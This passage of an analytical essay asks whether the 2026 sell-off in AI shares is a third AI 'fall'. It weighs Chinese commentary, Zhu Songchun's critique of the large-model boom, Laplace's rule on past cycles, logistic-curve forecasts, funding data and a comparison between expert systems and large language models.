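
### Is a third fall already under way?

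AI shares have fallen sharply since June 2026, and Jiuwanli notes that some have lost half their value. Chinese commentators mostly avoid calling this a crash. In July, TMTPost's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026) ("AI starts squeezing out the bubble") described falling share prices at the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and said it is better to squeeze the bubble out early than late. Jiuwanli also describes a gradual squeeze and thinks a full repeat of the 2000 crash is unlikely.

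The commentator Kaisen Guancha prefers the word "adjustment" in *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* (2026) ("AI enters its 2.0 stage: call it an adjustment, not a bubble"). The article argues that a bubble bursts only when the market's faith in the technology itself is shaken, and that investors still believe in AI but are asking when it will make money. The distinction is useful because shares can fall while the technology improves, but very few crashes would count as a burst under this definition. Many investors were ruined after 2000 even though people kept using the internet.

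Most of these writers compare AI with the internet or the railways and leave out the AI winters. That is reasonable, since they are writing about share prices and debt, while the winters largely affected research grants and a much smaller industry.

Other writers use the history of AI to raise expectations further. *AI歷史的重要里程碑* (2026) ("Important milestones in AI history"), an anniversary article in a Hong Kong journal, places the world at a turning point, with artificial general intelligence "widely predicted" within the next few years. Simon and Minsky made similar forecasts, though today's forecasters can cite much stronger results.

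### Zhu Songchun's rejection of the cycle

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, attacks the boom without predicting a fall. In the speech published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026) ("Zhu Songchun's 20,000-character speech"), he says AI has had no real trough (低潮) since deep learning took off in 2012, because the technology has kept developing. He thinks the real problem is how to respond rationally to one hot topic after another, not the cycle of booms and troughs.

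Zhu examines the political narrative behind the boom, the way the boom is marketed and the resulting bubble. In his account of the politics, globalization gave way to "America First" after 2016, and the United States then made artificial general intelligence the strategic goal it needed for its rivalry with China. He argues that advanced AI has become a controlled national resource, citing an American order of June 2026 that temporarily cut off foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models.

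Zhu says that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington promote this story together, drawing capital from around the world into American data centers, power grids and chip factories. He thinks Washington deliberately tolerates the bubble. In his account, when the internet bubble burst, the optical cables and trained engineers stayed in the United States and supported two decades of technological dominance. This is the same recovery argument, but Zhu presents it as an American strategy that other countries are paying for.

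Zhu lists three misjudgments that sellers of AI have turned into marketing. The first is that large models amount to general intelligence, or soon will. He regards them as statistical pattern-matchers that don't truly understand or reason. The second, which he calls the scaling law, is that general intelligence will emerge if developers keep adding data, parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and computing power. The third is that AI could wipe out humanity. Zhu thinks this warning is partly a sales technique, since a dangerous product sounds powerful, and he accuses Anthropic of using it to raise its value before its stock-market listing. He adds that safety and regulation do matter.

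The third part of his critique is headed "value overdrawn and resources misplaced". Zhu wants China to do no less AI research, but to base it on a different theory, in which intelligence comes from a system's own values and active exploration instead of from fitting outside data. His institute works on that theory, so he has a professional stake in the failure of the large-model approach.

Zhu is right that research has advanced without a break since 2012. Yang's account of the years after AlphaGo is compatible with this, because only attention and venture capital dipped then. Although Zhu rejects cycles in the technology, his introduction mentions the "cyclical return" of industrial bubbles, so he still accepts cycles in finance, which are a risk for people who lend to data centers.

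Zhu's technical claims have held up less well. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with his view that large models can't really reason. He also says that industry has yet to adopt AI on a large scale, although Google's Gemini app had a billion users by October. He takes the swings in technology shares to confirm the doubts he voiced about large models in January 2025, but share prices reflect expected profits and can fall while the models improve. Warnings of extinction may be sincere or correct even if a company profits from them. Yoshua Bengio, an academic with no large model to sell, signed the best-known call for a pause in 2023.

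## How much can past cycles tell us about this one?

Two falls are very little evidence, and a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little. Suppose that every AI boom has the same chance of ending in a fall, and that before looking at history, any chance from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that the next rise ends in a fall is then:

(falls + 1) / (completed rises + 2)

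This amounts to adding two imaginary booms to the record, one that ended in a fall and one that didn't. Two falls after two rises then give (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 3/4, so half of the cases behind the estimate are imaginary. The estimate is also very imprecise, since on the same assumptions there is a 95% probability that the true chance of a fall lies between 29% and 99%.

The answer also changes with the way people count:

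| What counts as a case | Falls | Cases | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises, each ending in a fall | 2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Two rises, with no real fall in the 1970s | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| One long rise from 1956 to 1987 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Each year since 1956 | 2 | 70 | 1/24 per year |

Someone who accepts Haigh's doubts about the first winter could choose either of the middle rows.

The assumptions are doubtful too. The booms differed in technology, size and funders, so there is little reason to assume they were equally likely to fail. They also weren't independent, since today's investors have read about the earlier falls. People usually call a boom finished only once it has collapsed. If that is what "completed" means, every completed rise ends in a fall by definition, and counting them is no evidence that today's boom will end the same way.

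Even if 3/4 were right, it would only be the chance of a fall at some point. That fall could come next month or in 2050, be a mild dip or a long slump, and affect research grants or share prices.

### Fitting curves to the waves

Yearly data offer more to work with than two or three whole booms. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe AI history as "three peaks and two troughs" and model it as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave. A logistic curve is S-shaped: growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Their formula is:

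L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ) / wᵢ))

Here *t* is the year, a₀ is the starting value and Σ means adding up the waves. Each wave *i* has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. The midpoint is the year when the wave is growing fastest and has reached half its ceiling, and the width is larger for slower waves.

The main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems in each year from 1950 to 2023. For the current wave, the best fit has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, a midpoint in mid-2024 and a width, w, of 4.33 years. Jin and colleagues treat a wave as over two standard deviations after its midpoint. One standard deviation is πw/√3, or 7.9 years here, so by this rule the wave ends in 2040. By then the fitted curve has reached 97% of its ceiling and is growing at a tenth of its top speed. A similar fit to the number of AI papers gives an end date of 2036. Jin and colleagues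 therefore expect this wave to level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another wave, which they think will probably happen.

The levelling-off comes from the choice of curve. Every logistic curve has a ceiling, so the data can affect only how high it is and when the curve levels off. Here they constrain both only weakly, because they stop before the fitted midpoint. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exponential, and doubling the ceiling while moving the midpoint three years later (w × ln 2) would hardly change that early part. Only the last few data points help much in locating the bend.

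Jin and colleagues also tested other formulas. A single exponential curve fitted badly, which they take as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But a single exponential can't reproduce three waves, so a bad fit was inevitable. A fairer test would have used two finished S-curves followed by an exponential, which they didn't try. They did try a formula from research on financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. It scored 168.9 on a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, against 168.6 for the S-curves (lower is better). On that measure, the two formulas fit the past about equally well, yet they imply opposite futures. The bubble formula's average percentage error was much larger, however, at 15% against 3%.

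The fitted numbers are also inconsistent with each other. When the researchers split the systems by origin, growth peaked between 2017 and 2022 for each of the three groups: universities, companies and collaborations between them. The total therefore can't keep accelerating until 2024 unless systems from elsewhere account for the difference. The ceilings for the three groups also add up to only about 1,190.

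The second wave in this model grows fastest in 1993, at the end of the second AI winter by the usual dates, so the model's waves don't match the booms of the standard account. The model also has flat stretches instead of falls, because a cumulative total can never go down. It is a reasonable picture of what would happen if deep learning followed an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that it will follow one.

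### Smaller booms within AI

Another way to get more cases is to look at individual technologies. Dongcha Beating (动察Beating), the publisher of the Huxiu study, identified at least fifteen "technology stories" (技术叙事) that investors had fallen for, from Lisp machines to self-driving cars. It gathered 914 companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange listings, research reports and databases of defunct companies. It then added up their funding by story and year, in 2025 dollars.

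At this level, falls are common. In 14 of 84 year-to-year comparisons, a story lost more than half its funding. Companies automating office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Funding for self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, but reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

Total private investment in AI was much steadier, dropping from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rising to $344.7 billion in 2025. Dongcha Beating concludes that investors "change tables" (换桌) but rarely leave AI altogether. These totals, from Stanford University's AI Index, support that claim only from 2013 on, a period covering a single boom that hadn't ended. In the late 1980s, by the study's own account, money and people left the field at the same time. Attendance at the main American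 AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

Investors who lose faith in large models may also find it harder this time to move their money to another branch of AI, because no other branch could easily absorb so much. Developers of the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, almost sixteen times as much as self-driving companies. AI as a whole received 82.7% of American venture capital, up from 35.3% in 2021.

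The study's dated promises need similar care. Only about 10% of those with a stated outcome came true on time, and the median unkept promise has already taken 3.7 times as long as promised. These figures are useful for discounting a company's timetable, but the collection is weighted heavily toward Elon Musk and self-driving cars. Bold promises are also more likely than cautious ones to make the news, and so to be included.

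The choice of companies has the same problem. Dongcha Beating looked for companies that mattered in each story, so small firms that failed unnoticed are probably missing. Only 25 of the 188 companies that closed or were bought did so before 2009, so there is also little data on the early decades. The study also combines five signs of investor enthusiasm, such as the time between funding rounds, into a "temperature index" and finds that 2026 is by far the hottest year. The index starts in 2016, so it can't show whether 2026 is hotter than 1986.

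### Expert systems and large models

Ted Senator makes a closer comparison of just two booms. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, sets aside whether language models can reason and looks at how people adopted and later abandoned expert systems. He finds several likenesses:

- **One method takes over.** At the main American AI conference, one paper title mentioned large language models in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.
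- **The method needs special hardware.** Lisp machines filled this role in the 1980s, and AI chips do now.
- **Companies start with the technology and then look for a use.** Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

He also points out that expert systems often handled only a small part of a job. Doctors gained little from diagnosis programs because diagnosis takes up little of their working day. There are signs of the same problem today. A Deutsche Bank review of seventy years of AI, by its strategist Adrian Cox, reports that American workers spend an average of 6% of their working time on AI-related tasks and save only about 2% of their hours. These figures come from Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the review, *人工智能70年* ("Seventy years of AI", 2026). Cox expects businesses to need years to reorganize their work around AI, so the savings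 could still become large.

The differences are at least as important. Language models learn from text on the internet instead of relying on hand-written rules. Manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas AI chips now come from some of the world's richest companies and are part of general computing infrastructure. Investment has also grown, from about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 to more than $252 billion in corporate investment in AI in 2024, according to Senator.

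Senator sees three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of expectations and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes an ordinary tool. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome.

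These endings can overlap. Senator's example of an explosion is the internet, which transformed the world despite the crash of 2000. Expert systems also found a more realistic use after their decline, when rule-processing became a standard feature of Oracle's databases. Comparing the cycles without considering what the models can do leaves out the most important difference. Customers gave up on expert systems partly because the programs couldn't learn and grew expensive to maintain. A company using a large model can replace it with a better one a few months later.

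### Is 2026 the third fall?

How much past cycles can tell us about this one depends on what counts as a fall. In *如何监测AI泡沫?* ("How to monitor the AI bubble"), Liu Gang and Yang Xuanting (2026), analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC, argue that declaring a bubble or no bubble at any one moment is arbitrary. They prefer to track demand, cash flow, sources of funding and outside constraints separately, and in July they saw no general bubble. Separate measures are also useful for comparing this cycle with past ones, because capability, use, spending and share prices have moved very differently.

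AI capability has risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for a new model. Capability did not rise like this just before the fall of the late 1980s, when companies were finding their expert systems harder to maintain.

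Use is growing as well. Jinduan reports that outside developers sent Google's models more than four times as much work in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Revenue is more mixed. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Rivals may have taken some of the growth, so OpenAI's flat revenue doesn't prove that demand has stalled. But Cox had already warned that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on growth well beyond anything Google, Meta or Nvidia achieved.

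Capital spending is still climbing. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion. Dongcha Beating estimates that American investment in information equipment and software has reached 5.37% of GDP, above its peak in the internet bubble.

Only share prices have clearly fallen. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, reports that on 30 November the main American index of chip shares closed 35.5% below its record of 22 June, though still 33% higher than at the start of the year.

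The fall soon spread beyond chipmakers. On 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3.7% and closed more than 10% below its recent high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). By early December, losses were again concentrated in fewer companies. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that the index fell 1.5% on 4 December even though more of its stocks rose than fell.

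Nvidia's fall is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. The Huxiu study says the company lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks. Two news reports support this figure. IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026) gives a peak value of about $5.88 trillion, and the German report *2,7 Billionen Dollar futsch* (2026) ("2.7 trillion dollars gone") gives the loss. By 30 November the shares had recovered to 37% below their peak. But the German report attributes the fall to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom American politicians were questioning about advanced chips that had ended up in China. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had also risen 103% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Broadcom, another big maker of AI chips, lost less than 1% in November,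 while Nvidia lost 25%.

High share prices are a risk in themselves. Cox finds that American shares are nearly as expensive as in 2000, relative to the past ten years of earnings. He links each earlier peak to a new technology: electricity in 1899, radio and cars in 1929, electronics in 1966 and the internet in 2000. Four peaks are better evidence than two AI winters, but in hindsight people can link almost any period to some new technology.

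2026 has brought a serious fall in AI shares, but not an AI winter. Investors were still supplying enormous sums in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the 19th, a day before the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Anyone who calls this the third fall is not using the definition that gives two earlier falls, and would also have to count earlier crashes in technology shares.

A winter could still follow, because share prices can fall long before companies cut their budgets. Zhu Songchun may be right that the technology has had no trough since 2012, but its progress now depends far more on money than it did in the 1990s. Researchers could keep developing neural networks on modest budgets during the last winter. Cox reports that the computing power used to train leading systems has grown about fourfold a year in the deep-learning era. If lenders and shareholders stopped paying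 for that growth, AI would probably improve more slowly too.
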